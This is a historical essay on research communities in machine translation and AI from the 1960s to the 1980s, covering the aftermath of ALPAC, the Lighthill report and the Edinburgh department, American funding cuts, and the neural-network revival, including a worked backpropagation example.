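### Groups that closed and researchers who moved

By ALPAC's count, NSF had supported machine translation or related work at 12 American institutions since 1954. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a small number of American institutions still had projects, and named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA as examples. Georgetown's government funding had stopped four years earlier. Hutchins adds Wayne State University, which continued until 1972. We can't tell from these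 counts exactly how many groups closed, because the 12 were not all active at once and Nelson's list was not complete.

Harvard's funding continued after its translation project ended. In June 1964 NSF gave the university $240,500, its largest grant there, and ALPAC counted this as support for machine translation. By then Oettinger and his colleague Susumu Kuno had built a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It listed every structure the grammar allowed, and ordinary sentences turned out to have far more of them than linguists had expected. The researchers had redirected their work, which the grant's heading does not show.

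Yngve is harder to classify because he kept the original aim but worked on something else to reach it. He told the committee that machine translation served "no useful purpose without postediting", but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day and said he was dedicated to finding the basic knowledge it required. In 1965 he had a new NSF grant of $294,000 at the University of Chicago.

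Most of the leaders stayed close to the field. *Reflections on 20 Years of the ACL* (Walker, 1982) lists the professional association's officers, including Harry Josselson of Wayne State as secretary-treasurer until 1971 and Hays as editor of its new journal from 1974. The list leaves out the programmers and dictionary compilers who had worked on the same grants and would have been the easiest to lay off.

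### The association changes its name

The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, founded on 13 June 1962, became the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) at its annual meeting on 24 July 1968.

Members had first approved the name change in 1963, a year before the ALPAC committee met, so the idea did not come from embarrassment over the committee's report. The association ruled that vote out of order because it had not amended its constitution. Walker, who was president in 1968, said the main reason for the change was a recognition that the field "needed to address more basic issues first". He added that not everyone agreed, and that the ALPAC report had become the focus of the argument. He also mentioned growing interest in using computational linguistics to search for information and to analyse literary style.

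Walker was writing 14 years later about a decision made during his own presidency, so he may have made it sound more principled than it was, though the 1963 vote supports his account. The new name was also more accurate, because many members had stopped working on translation. But it left out the work of any members still building translation systems.

The journal kept "Mechanical Translation" in its title for a little longer. *Open letter from the president* (Plath, 1970) reported that members at the May 1969 annual meeting voted overwhelmingly to end the association's sponsorship of the journal as soon as possible. Yngve agreed to close the journal after a final volume for articles he had already accepted. He thought its title had become less and less effective at attracting suitable articles.

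### Those who carried on

Winfred Lehmann's group at the University of Texas continued its work until 1975. Lehmann (1997) credited Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, who funded the Texas centre and a commercial system called LOGOS. One sympathetic official could therefore keep a group funded after the government as a whole had lost interest. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978.

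Peter Toma relied on customers to continue his work. He had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and set up a company, Computer Concepts. In one of the four sample translations that ALPAC printed, the company's prototype rendered mice as "meeth" and guinea pigs as "sea SVINKI". Toma developed his approach into SYSTRAN, which replaced the Air Force's existing translation machine in 1970. The European Commission bought a version in 1976.

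ALPAC had defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and by that definition SYSTRAN's predecessors had failed. But Hutchins notes that the early systems satisfied many people who needed information quickly, despite the disappointing quality. Toma could sell to these readers without solving the problems that had stopped the academic groups.

The Canadian government funded the University of Montreal's translation group, TAUM. The government had to publish in both English and French, a requirement ALPAC had never considered, so it needed far more translation than the American agencies did. TAUM's METEO program entered regular use in 1977, translating weather forecasts into French. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, so ambiguities like the onion and the bow rarely came up. The group also tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which were much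 harder, and lost its government funding in 1981.

Research continued in Europe too. Bernard Vauquois's group in Grenoble worked on translating Russian into French. In the Soviet Union, Igor Mel'čuk and his colleagues kept developing a theory of language that had grown out of translation research. Mel'čuk emigrated in 1977 and joined the University of Montreal. American funding decisions mattered much less in these places, but a researcher in Texas could not easily move to any of them.

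### How long recovery took

In *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001), Hutchins writes that American research virtually ended for more than a decade, while in his article on ALPAC he writes that substantial American funding was gone for about twenty years. Both can be right, since Siemens and other private sponsors returned before the American government did. The government began to change course only around 1992, when an official panel reported on machine translation in Japan and the Pentagon's ARPA was again supporting the field.

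Competition from abroad probably helped. Lehmann (1989) describes another National Academy of Sciences committee that named a translating telephone as one of six major challenges after learning that Japan had set aside $120 million to build one. Lehmann was still angry about ALPAC and blamed it for great damage to research and to the country. He was not a neutral source, since he had testified to the committee and spent much of his career on machine translation.

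The researchers who had stayed in the field contributed to its recovery but did not lead most of it. Toma's system was in daily use, and Lehmann's group had its German sponsor. Jaime Carbonell, who chaired the 1992 panel, was a schoolboy when the ALPAC report came out. The statistical methods that transformed the field came from an IBM group that had worked on speech recognition and did not call its work AI. The group trained its models on the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament.

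## Symbolic AI in the 1970s: Britain after the Lighthill report, and the United States

When James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council (SRC) in 1972, he cited the ALPAC report on machine translation with approval. His own report, which the council published in 1973, harmed British AI research. It has a reputation similar to ALPAC's and is blamed in short histories for a British AI winter. But the senior researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres, had been falling out for years before his review, and several of their best-known moves had little to do with him. In the United States, a few leading laboratories lost large military grants in the 1970s, while the number of people interested in AI kept rising.

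### Quarrels at Edinburgh

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, started a small research group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963. By 1966 he had a department, and had persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him from Cambridge. According to Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the three disagreed from the outset about what AI was for. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would help explain the mind. Howe took over Gregory's group in 1970 and later ran the whole department for 19 years, so he knew the quarrels at first hand but was hardly neutral.

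The disputes also covered administrative work and access to computers, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which mentions a plan to move Longuet-Higgins's group to a new department. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university then replaced the department with a School of Artificial Intelligence, run by a committee, and gave each research group the status of a department. Bernard Meltzer's group, which wrote programs to prove theorems, also joined the school.

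Relations with the rest of the university were also poor. James Fleck's 1982 study of AI, quoted in Agar's *What is science for* (2020), attributes other departments' hostility to AI's concentration of talent, its publicity and, above all, the freedom of its staff to do research while those departments had heavy teaching loads.

Howe writes that the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about the discord. The council probably had other reasons too. Lighthill mentioned a growing number of grant applications, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. The council also worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results. Agar, a historian, shows from Lighthill's papers that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent.

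### What Lighthill attacked

Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. The council published his report with four replies, and the whole exchange appears in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He divided the field into three categories:

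- *Advanced automation* (A) means building machines to do a particular job that people now do, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- *Computer-based study of the central nervous system* (C) means modelling how people and animals see, remember or use language, and comparing the models with experiments.
- *The bridge* (B) was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill also called it "building robots", and included any machine or program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job. Chess programs and hand-eye machines both counted.

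Lighthill was disappointed with all three areas. He thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted, and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all. But automation and the study of the nervous system had clear aims and some respectable results. Engineers could judge the work on automation, and psychologists and biologists could judge the work on the nervous system. He thought the bridge between them deserved support only if it supplied ideas to the other two, and he concluded that it had not.

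Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten. Lighthill found that programs coped with this only when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. The best chess programs, for example, played like a good club player, but they judged positions using a formula that people had written, so he gave those people most of the credit. He thought a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering on one side and psychology and neurobiology on the other.

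Many AI researchers were coming to the same view about knowledge. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the shift from general reasoning methods to stored knowledge as the crucial intellectual change of the period, and says insiders' histories agree. But Lighthill's conclusion about the bridge doesn't follow from this, because somebody still had to work out how a program should store and use knowledge.

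Agar traces the attack to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Michie's group was more practical than the attack implied. In 1969 Michie had set up a company with Howe to sell POP-2, a programming language that his colleagues Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall had designed. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's for the SRC in the mid-1960s. It showed automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumb-bell, with a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his scheme on Michie's map, directly or indirectly.

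### Four replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and he credited it with most of the ideas and programming languages that the other two categories used. But he was scathing about British work, and judged much of it to be seven years behind that of the main American laboratories. He advised the council against spending a sum like £1 million straight away, because there were too few first-class people to spend it on. He suggested sending young researchers to the United States and buying an American computer for them to use when they returned.

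Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities and thought people might do well to forget it. He warned the council against making any policy for the label, because that would either penalise good projects or waste money on bad ones.

Longuet-Higgins also agreed with Lighthill on most points, even though he worked in the same Edinburgh school as Michie. He thought AI's main value was scientific, as a way to state precise theories of thought and perception, and he suggested calling the subject "cognitive science".

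Michie replied that a robot was a piece of test equipment, like the wind tunnels aeronautical engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. He argued that nobody calls wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft and birds. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' papers without asking for their opinions. Some of them soon responded. John McCarthy of Stanford joined Michie and Gregory in debating Lighthill on television, and Nils Nilsson and Charles Rosen of SRI wrote to the SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers.

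In Hirschman's terms, all this was voice, but the British researchers used it for different purposes. Michie wanted to defend and expand AI. Longuet-Higgins wanted to keep its scientific half under a new name, and Needham saw no need for a field called AI. A council looking for reasons to withhold money could find them in the replies as well as in the report.

### What the council did

McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report was meant to help the SRC decide on requests for AI grants. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the SRC's usual committees. He also removed his comments on particular British research from the published version, so the SRC may have read criticisms that the researchers concerned had no chance to answer.

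The end of British funding is hard to attribute to a single decision. A later introduction to the volume by Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC, which lasted almost a decade, but acknowledges that research continued. Howe describes the loss of confidence in almost the same words, so one account probably borrowed from the other, and they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

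The Lighthill report probably did more to prevent growth than to shut down existing work. In 1972 a panel of the SRC's own computing committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, and Sutherland had asked for a generous supply of studentships. No support on that scale followed until the 1980s. This would mainly have hurt students who might otherwise have entered AI during those years.

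Edinburgh's researchers did at least get to use a DEC-10. David Warren wrote his influential version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for that machine in the second half of the 1970s.

### Where the Edinburgh researchers went

The report cannot have caused Gregory's move to Bristol, which happened three years before it came out. It could have prompted Longuet-Higgins, whose doctoral students included Geoffrey Hinton, to leave for Sussex in 1974, but he had agreed with most of it. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill blamed both departures on the difficulties inside the department.

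Longuet-Higgins left during a second reorganisation. The School had not stopped the quarrels, and in 1974 a university committee recommended replacing it with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie. Lighthill later claimed some of the credit, writing that the atmosphere after his report had allowed the university to sideline Michie and that AI at Edinburgh had flourished as a result. Howe attributes the reorganisation to tensions between senior staff. The university had been trying to separate them since 1970, so the report probably made it easier to do what the university already wanted.

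Michie's career suffered most visibly. By 1973 Edinburgh's robot, FREDDY II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but in 1974 Michie was outside the main department. He had his unit until 1977, according to Tate's *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh* (2022). He kept working on machine intelligence and continued to complain about Lighthill into the 1980s. In 1982 he accepted early retirement from Edinburgh, and he then helped to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which did the same kind of research.

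Most of the others who were there in 1974 joined the new department. Meltzer became its first head and retired in 1977. Popplestone stayed, as did Burstall until 1979, when he and his colleague Gordon Plotkin moved to the theory group in Edinburgh's computer science department. Howe lists the theory of computation among the AI department's main subjects before they left, so their research probably changed little with the move.

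The reorganisation gave at least one junior researcher, Alan Bundy, a permanent career. He had expected to have to leave Edinburgh sooner or later, and told Archives of IT that he had been lucky to get the first lectureship in the new department. He recalled that earlier general meetings had been "riotous", with the professors arguing among themselves, and that he was relieved when Meltzer called the new department's first meeting boring.

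Several younger researchers left Edinburgh around this time. Robert Boyer and J Moore, two Americans who were building a theorem-proving program together, went to California in 1973, Boyer to SRI and Moore to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Pat Hayes moved to the University of Essex at about the same time. Robert Kowalski, whose work on logic as a programming language was a basis for Prolog, moved to Imperial College London in 1975. Harry Barrow, one of the builders of FREDDY, was working at SRI by then.

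These look mostly like ordinary career moves. All five stayed in AI or close to it, and Boyer and Moore might well have gone home whatever Lighthill wrote. But young researchers on short contracts also have to guess whether they will find a permanent job, and the report can only have made British prospects look worse. It may have influenced Barrow, since Lighthill had attacked robotics most directly. Without the researchers' own accounts of why they moved, we can't tell how much the report mattered.

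### Whether AI survived at only two or three universities

Britain had little AI research to lose when the Lighthill report appeared. The later introduction to the report names only two main research groups in 1973, at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Sutherland could find only one postgraduate course in the country, at Edinburgh. Some histories claim that the government stopped supporting AI at all but two or three universities after the report. That makes the losses sound large, but the small number of remaining centres doesn't show that many others had closed.

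The claim is also too strict if it refers to individuals rather than large groups. Hayes at Essex and Kowalski at Imperial were both well-known AI researchers, and Gregory was still studying perception at Bristol. Whether such people count depends on whether logic programming and the psychology of vision count as AI, and the council could have funded them under several headings.

AI research at Edinburgh only narrowly survived. Howe writes that the department had only four academic staff before it began to expand in 1983. He lists its main work in those years as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and, until Burstall left, the theory of computation. He does not list robotics, although it had been the subject of the group's most famous project.

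In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie also refers to "those who stayed in Britain" through the AI winter, which implies that a fair number left. He gives no figure in that passage.

The Edinburgh department made itself more secure by teaching undergraduates, which it began doing in its first year. The groups that came before it had taught only postgraduates, which was one cause of the resentment that Fleck described. By 1982 the department offered a joint degree with linguistics. Howe describes the teaching as a decision to integrate with the rest of the faculty, but it would also have been a sensible defence, because lecturers who teach a degree course are harder to get rid of than researchers on a grant.

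### Money returns for "intelligent knowledge-based systems"

British AI's next big opportunity came in September 1982, when the research council, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, took up the meeting's findings. It paid for joint information technology projects between British companies and universities.

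Japan had announced its Fifth Generation computing project shortly before, and other governments feared falling behind. Howe writes that the version of Prolog Warren had developed at Edinburgh during the lean years strongly influenced the Japanese project.

Howe's department used the funding that followed Alvey to grow from four academic staff to fifteen. In 1983 it opened a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, which came to produce 40 to 50 graduates a year. Many of the department's roughly 60 doctoral students came from this course. The number of people entering the field therefore recovered within a few years of the funding, but most of them were not the people who had been turned away in the previous decade.

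The label was partly a renaming. At Edinburgh the new money supported knowledge-based systems, but also robotics, mathematical reasoning and language processing, much of which Lighthill had put in his bridge category. The label also described a real change, since a program that uses stored engineering knowledge to advise engineers is the kind of automation he had recommended. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he forecast. That was a fair claim about expert systems, but his forecast that the field would split up was less accurate, because one Edinburgh department was running all these projects under the name of artificial intelligence.

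Edinburgh used the name "artificial intelligence" more widely after the Lighthill report than before it. Michie's department had been called Machine Intelligence, but the single department that replaced the School in 1974 kept "artificial intelligence" in its title until 1998. In 1983 Howe founded an Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute to work for companies. Needham had apparently accepted the label by October 1982, when he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report on "Artificial Intelligence research in the UK" that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

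### The American cuts

In the United States, the main risk for AI researchers was depending on one military funder, ARPA, and no single report did as much damage as Lighthill's did in Britain. The Mansfield amendment exposed this risk by requiring military relevance. Congress softened the wording the following year, but laboratories used to broad grants increasingly had to promise something specific. This changed what AI researchers wrote in proposals, but it is much harder to show that it pushed particular people out of the field.

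Shakey, the SRI robot that ARPA stopped funding in the early 1970s, is a clearer case of lost money. The loss was a serious setback, but SRI remained one of the most influential places in AI. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and four of their eight authors were working at SRI at the time. Nilsson published another textbook in 1980 and later became a professor at Stanford.

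From 1971 to 1976, ARPA's speech-understanding programme funded several groups to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, met the main targets, but only for a narrow subject and a restricted grammar, and it was slow. ARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers had hoped for, and they could reasonably feel that they had lost their funding despite doing what ARPA had asked.

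Raj Reddy, who led the speech work at Carnegie Mellon, stayed there and continued it. He shared the 1994 Turing Award, partly for systems of this kind. His career suggests that a senior researcher at a strong university could lose a large programme without having to change subjects. But he is an example of someone who stayed and succeeded, so his career is little evidence of what happened to the junior staff on the same grants.

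### Winograd leaves during a boom

Terry Winograd had less obvious reason to leave AI than almost anyone. His program SHRDLU could hold a conversation about toy blocks and report what it had done with them and why. The journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave his thesis a whole issue in 1972. Lighthill added a postscript about the thesis to his report because some researchers had told him that it had restored their faith in AI. He praised it highly but doubted that the method would extend beyond the blocks, since a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about them.

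Winograd eventually came to a similar conclusion. Haigh reports that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that SHRDLU never worked reliably even in its own small world. The program did not lead to the more general language programs that people had hoped for. After MIT, Winograd went to Stanford, where he continued to work on language and on how to represent knowledge. Over the following years he turned from trying to make computers understand people to designing computers that were easier to use.

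His reasons seem to have been intellectual more than financial. He and Fernando Flores set them out in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), where they argued that understanding language depends on a background of shared practices that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules. If that is right, adding more knowledge to a program like SHRDLU would never be enough for it to understand language.

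In 1986 companies were competing for anyone with AI experience, and attendance at AI conferences was at its peak, so a count of people who left because of funding cuts would miss Winograd. He also had good alternatives to AI research, because his skills were useful in software design and he already held a university post. Someone who shared his doubts but had no such post might have kept quiet and taken one of the many jobs on offer.

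### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter, mostly by pointing to the growth of the research community. His best-known figures, which he repeats in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, are for SIGART's membership, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

The rise was about 23% a year, much faster than the growth of SIGART's parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery. But the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded by American universities grew almost as fast, from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 ten years later, or about 20% a year. So interest in AI may only have kept pace with the supply of new computer scientists. Even that would be hard to reconcile with a winter, when one would expect students to avoid the subject.

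Other evidence supports this. Nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery had treated AI in its model curriculum as an advanced option for a few students, and said a course on it would be essentially descriptive. Ten years later it recommended an AI elective and put LISP, the field's main programming language, into a core course. Universities that followed this advice needed people to teach AI, which gave researchers jobs that did not depend on ARPA.

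A membership total can still hide serious losses. If ARPA's cuts had put a hundred researchers at the leading laboratories out of work between 1973 and 1978, the loss would have been less than 5% of the 2,259 members that SIGART gained in that time. Haigh's figures are still good evidence against a general loss of interest.

### How a few laboratories shaped the memory

Haigh attributes the belief in a first winter to researchers at elite laboratories, who remembered their own difficulties as everyone's. In an account of his views, the podcast network TWiT describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and says that most working researchers were not in a crisis.

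A few institutions dominated the field's public voice. Haigh quotes Pamela McCorduck's count of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon and two of his former students gave three, a student of one of those students gave another, and Minsky and McCarthy gave one each. Haigh adds that the textbooks he found had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford.

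This makes Haigh's explanation plausible but doesn't quite prove it. One test would be to compare how researchers at ordinary universities described the 1970s at the time with how the founders described the decade later. The phrase "AI winter" may also have distorted memories, because once it existed, people could easily apply it to any earlier disappointment.

The explanation works less well for Britain. Edinburgh was also an elite laboratory, but it had housed so much of British AI that its troubles affected the field nationally. In 1975, American students who wanted to study AI could choose among a growing number of universities, while British students had very few places to go. By the end of the decade, the best known of these British places had four academic staff.

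## Neural-network researchers from 1971 to 2012

Two of Christopher Longuet-Higgins's students, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton, worked on neural networks when few people in artificial intelligence took them seriously. Frank Rosenblatt had died in 1971, and the two groups at Stanford and SRI had given up after failing to train networks with several layers. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide were in the field in the early 1970s. The field boomed in the late 1980s, fell out of fashion again about ten years later, and recovered fully only after AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

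### Outside AI in the 1970s

Most of the people who carried on worked outside the main American AI centres. Many were in Europe or Japan, and their employers usually thought of them as brain researchers, psychologists or engineers.

Some neural-network research did not require its funders to believe in artificial intelligence. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg, at a Max Planck institute in Göttingen, Germany, simulated how cells in the visual part of the brain could organise themselves without a teacher. He and Willshaw then modelled how nerve fibres might connect two sheets of cells so that neighbours in one sheet link to neighbours in the other. In 1982 Teuvo Kohonen, an engineer at Helsinki University of Technology, drew on their idea in a general method for arranging unlabelled data on a map.

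Kunihiko Fukushima worked in the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. He built the cognitron and the neocognitron, two networks modelled on the visual system. In the United States, the psychologist James Anderson studied associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern when given part of it.

Stephen Grossberg was in a more awkward position, because he taught at MIT alongside Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert from 1967 to 1975. He developed theories of how networks could sort their inputs into categories by themselves, and presented them as theories of the brain. In 1989 he wrote that Minsky and Papert had met his discoveries with "intellectual indifference and political hostility". Nobody doubts that he was isolated, but his account is not neutral, because he was still bitter even though he had won the argument by then.

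British funders had some reason to support such work even after the Lighthill report, which was more favourable to computer models of the nervous system than to robots. Hinton's doctoral thesis, on how parts of a network could cooperate to interpret an image, was fairly close to the research Lighthill approved of.

Von der Malsburg wanted to know how the brain wires itself, and a biology laboratory was a sensible place to find out. So not all of these researchers were using safer names to hide their work on neural networks.

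David Marr left neural-network theory for machine vision, which was then part of symbolic AI. He had made his name around 1970 with theories of the cerebellum and other parts of the brain as networks of neurons. During the 1970s he decided that these theories were incomplete, because researchers also had to work out what task the brain was performing, whatever hardware it used. He came to treat neurons as just one possible means of carrying out a computation. His stated reason for moving was intellectual, but the move also took him from a marginal field into a much better funded one.

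Later accounts tend to make the field sound emptier than it was. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a Financial Times profile of Yann LeCun that calls neural networks "practically a dead field" when he was a student in the 1980s. One reader objected that the field was not too dead for Bell Labs to hire him, but Bell Labs hired LeCun in 1988, after the revival had begun. The work of Kohonen, Fukushima and Grossberg is better evidence that people were still active in the field. But the field lacked a community, since most of them worked alone or in small groups and some barely knew of each other.

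### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

Anderson recalled that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". In 1979 he and Hinton organised a small, informal meeting in La Jolla, California, to introduce them to one another. The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group started at the University of California, San Diego, two years later. Its members and a few others also met about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist who took part, described these meetings as tough but supportive and compared the participants to a revolutionary cell.

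The PDP group brought together people who had persisted with neural networks, such as Hinton, and people who had become dissatisfied with symbolic AI, such as the psychologist David Rumelhart. In the late 1960s Rumelhart had taught courses from *Perceptrons* and from Minsky's book on symbolic methods, and had based his own research on the latter book. He turned to neural networks after struggling with schemas, the large symbolic structures that psychologists used to represent knowledge.

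His colleague Donald Norman had argued for years that any good model of the mind must tolerate errors and missing information, and critics had told him that nobody could build one. He wrote "Hurrah for our side" when the group's networks turned out to tolerate both.

Hinton made the change easier by describing neural networks in terms that symbolic researchers already knew. These researchers often used semantic networks, diagrams in which each node stands for a concept and each link for a relation such as "is a". Hinton proposed that a concept such as "elephant" could instead be a pattern of activity across many units, so that losing one unit would not lose the concept. Some of the group's early models still used one unit per word or letter, so researchers could switch in stages without discarding all their earlier work.

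The group had 16 members when it published its two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986. Most were in psychology, cognitive science or biology, and only a few worked in computer science departments. The title avoided the word "perceptron" and linked the research to parallel computers, which were attracting a lot of interest. Symbolic AI was still booming, so its later fall in standing can't explain how the revival began.

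### What backpropagation solved

The perceptron researchers could not train a network's middle units because nobody knew what those units should produce. All-or-nothing units made this worse by hiding small improvements. Backpropagation solves both problems.

Take the smallest possible case, with one input x, one middle unit and one output unit. The weight w connects the input to the middle unit, and the weight v connects the middle unit to the output. Each unit passes its total input s through a smooth S-shaped function instead of a threshold:

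f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The middle unit therefore produces h = f(wx), and the output unit produces y = f(vh). If the desired output is d, training goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards to find h and y.
2. Compute an error signal for the output unit, δ_out = (d − y) × y(1 − y). The term y(1 − y) is the slope of the S-curve at that point, so it measures how much a small change in the unit's input would alter its output.
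3. Pass the signal back through the connecting weight to get one for the middle unit, δ_mid = δ_out × v × h(1 − h). If a middle unit feeds several output units, add up what comes back from each.
4. Raise v by η × δ_out × h and w by η × δ_mid × x, where η sets the step size.

These formulas come from the chain rule of calculus, and each weight moves in the direction that reduces the squared error.

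Suppose x = 1, w = 0, v = −1, d = 1 and η = 1. Then h is 0.5 and y is about 0.378, which is too low. The output signal is about 0.146. The rule uses it to compute the middle signal, about −0.037, without needing a right answer for the middle unit. Because v is negative, the middle unit's activity lowers the output, so the rule reduces that activity by lowering w to −0.037. It also raises v to −0.927, and the next output is about 0.388.

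Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Widrow and Lehr credit Paul Werbos, who developed it in 1971 and published it in his 1974 dissertation, where almost nobody noticed it. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982 and published a report on it in 1985. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who had also rediscovered it, explained it clearly enough for it to catch on. Engineers had been using closely related mathematics in control theory for years.

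Rumelhart and his colleagues tested the rule on the functions that Minsky and Papert had made famous. A small network learned exclusive-or after seeing each of the four input pairs 558 times, or 2,232 presentations in all. Another learned whether the number of 1s among four inputs was odd or even after 45,200 presentations. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that they could not tell whether this result was good or bad. Their doubt was reasonable, because a network that needs so many trials for four inputs might need impractically many for forty. Training could also fail by settling on weights that no small change would improve, even though better ones existed.

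NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in a summer, made a stronger impression. It learned to pronounce English text, reading seven letters at a time and choosing a sound for the middle one. In one experiment it reached 95% accuracy on its training text and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, still did better. Admirers of NETtalk often said that DECtalk had taken 15 years, but Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, said that the comparable part had taken three years.

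### The growth of 1986 to 1988

Attendance at meetings shows how quickly people arrived:

| Meeting | People attending |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, April 1986 | 160 |
| First International Conference on Neural Networks, June 1987 | 1,500 |
| Second International Conference on Neural Networks, 1988 | 2,200 |

The table probably exaggerates the growth, because the early meetings were small by design and the organisers at Snowbird ran out of room. But other counts also show a jump. In an earlier study, based on the abstracts of 2,740 papers, Rappa and Debackere estimated that the research community grew from 200 people in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. The International Neural Network Society had 1,200 members by the end of 1987, its first year, and 3,500 by 1989.

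The change appeared in the literature a little later. McCain (2005), who mapped research topics from citations, found that the number of clusters on neural networks rose eightfold from 1989 to 1990. Dating the revival from citations would therefore place it about three years after most of the newcomers started, because they first had to write papers and other people had to cite them.

A few early researchers did return. Bernard Widrow had spent about 20 years on adaptive filters when he heard about the Snowbird meeting in 1986. He remembered that nobody there recognised him until a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, and he raised his hand and introduced himself. Then everybody wanted to hear about the old days. In 1987 he and two colleagues devised a rule for training several layers of all-or-nothing units, which he had failed to do in the 1960s. The next year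 he directed a study of neural networks for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and became president of the new society.

Widrow could return easily because he still had a laboratory at Stanford and the mathematics of his filters had come from neural networks. Widrow and Lehr list the Army, NASA, Lockheed and the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") among their sponsors in 1990. They also list the Rome Air Development Center, the Air Force laboratory that had supported machine translation after ALPAC. Hinton, by contrast, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in Star Wars, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM.

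Returners like Widrow were a small minority. In early 1990 Rappa and Debackere surveyed about 700 neural-network researchers and found that three quarters had entered the field since 1984. Entry peaked in 1986 and 1987, when 310 of the respondents joined. About 34% had a background in electrical engineering, 19% in physical science and 18% in computer science, but only 5% in psychology or cognitive science, the disciplines that had led the revival. Their paper, *Bootleggers and bandwagoners*, takes its title from nicknames for the early and late entrants.

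DARPA's main programme came too late to have started the rush into neural networks. Widrow's study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or nearly $49 million a year. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year, and expected projects to begin in July 1989, by which time thousands of people had already joined the field. DARPA's deputy director of research admitted that even this smaller programme was a gamble, because no theory showed that large networks would do well on large problems. The endorsement may still have mattered more than the money, because DARPA had backed symbolic AI for so long.

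### Were the early entrants really more determined?

Survey respondents also reported what had attracted them to the field and what would make them leave. Rappa and Debackere called the quarter who had entered the field earliest pioneers. The pioneers said they cared more than later entrants about the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less about funding, recognition or the opinions of leading researchers. They planned to stay for more than ten years, while later entrants typically planned to stay for two to five. In a sample of 377 academics, nearly 70% of the pioneers had started in the field as students, compared with 54% of the later entrants.

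The survey went to people who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, so it missed any pioneer who had quit in 1975 and can't show that persisters are a special kind of person. If 100 people had entered the field in the early 1970s and the 60 least committed had left by 1988, a survey of the other 40 would find an unusually committed group even if the original 100 had been ordinary.

Rappa and Debackere recognise that older pioneers were more likely to have retired, which may partly explain why so many of those left had started as students. They thought only a study following people over time could settle the question. About 38% of researchers replied to the survey, and people who had stuck with the subject for decades may have been keener to answer.

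The finding about students seems more useful than the one about character. A student has no reputation or grant to lose, and may not yet know that senior people think a topic is finished. But students usually need a supervisor who will let them work on it, so a few sympathetic professors can matter a lot.

### Out of fashion again

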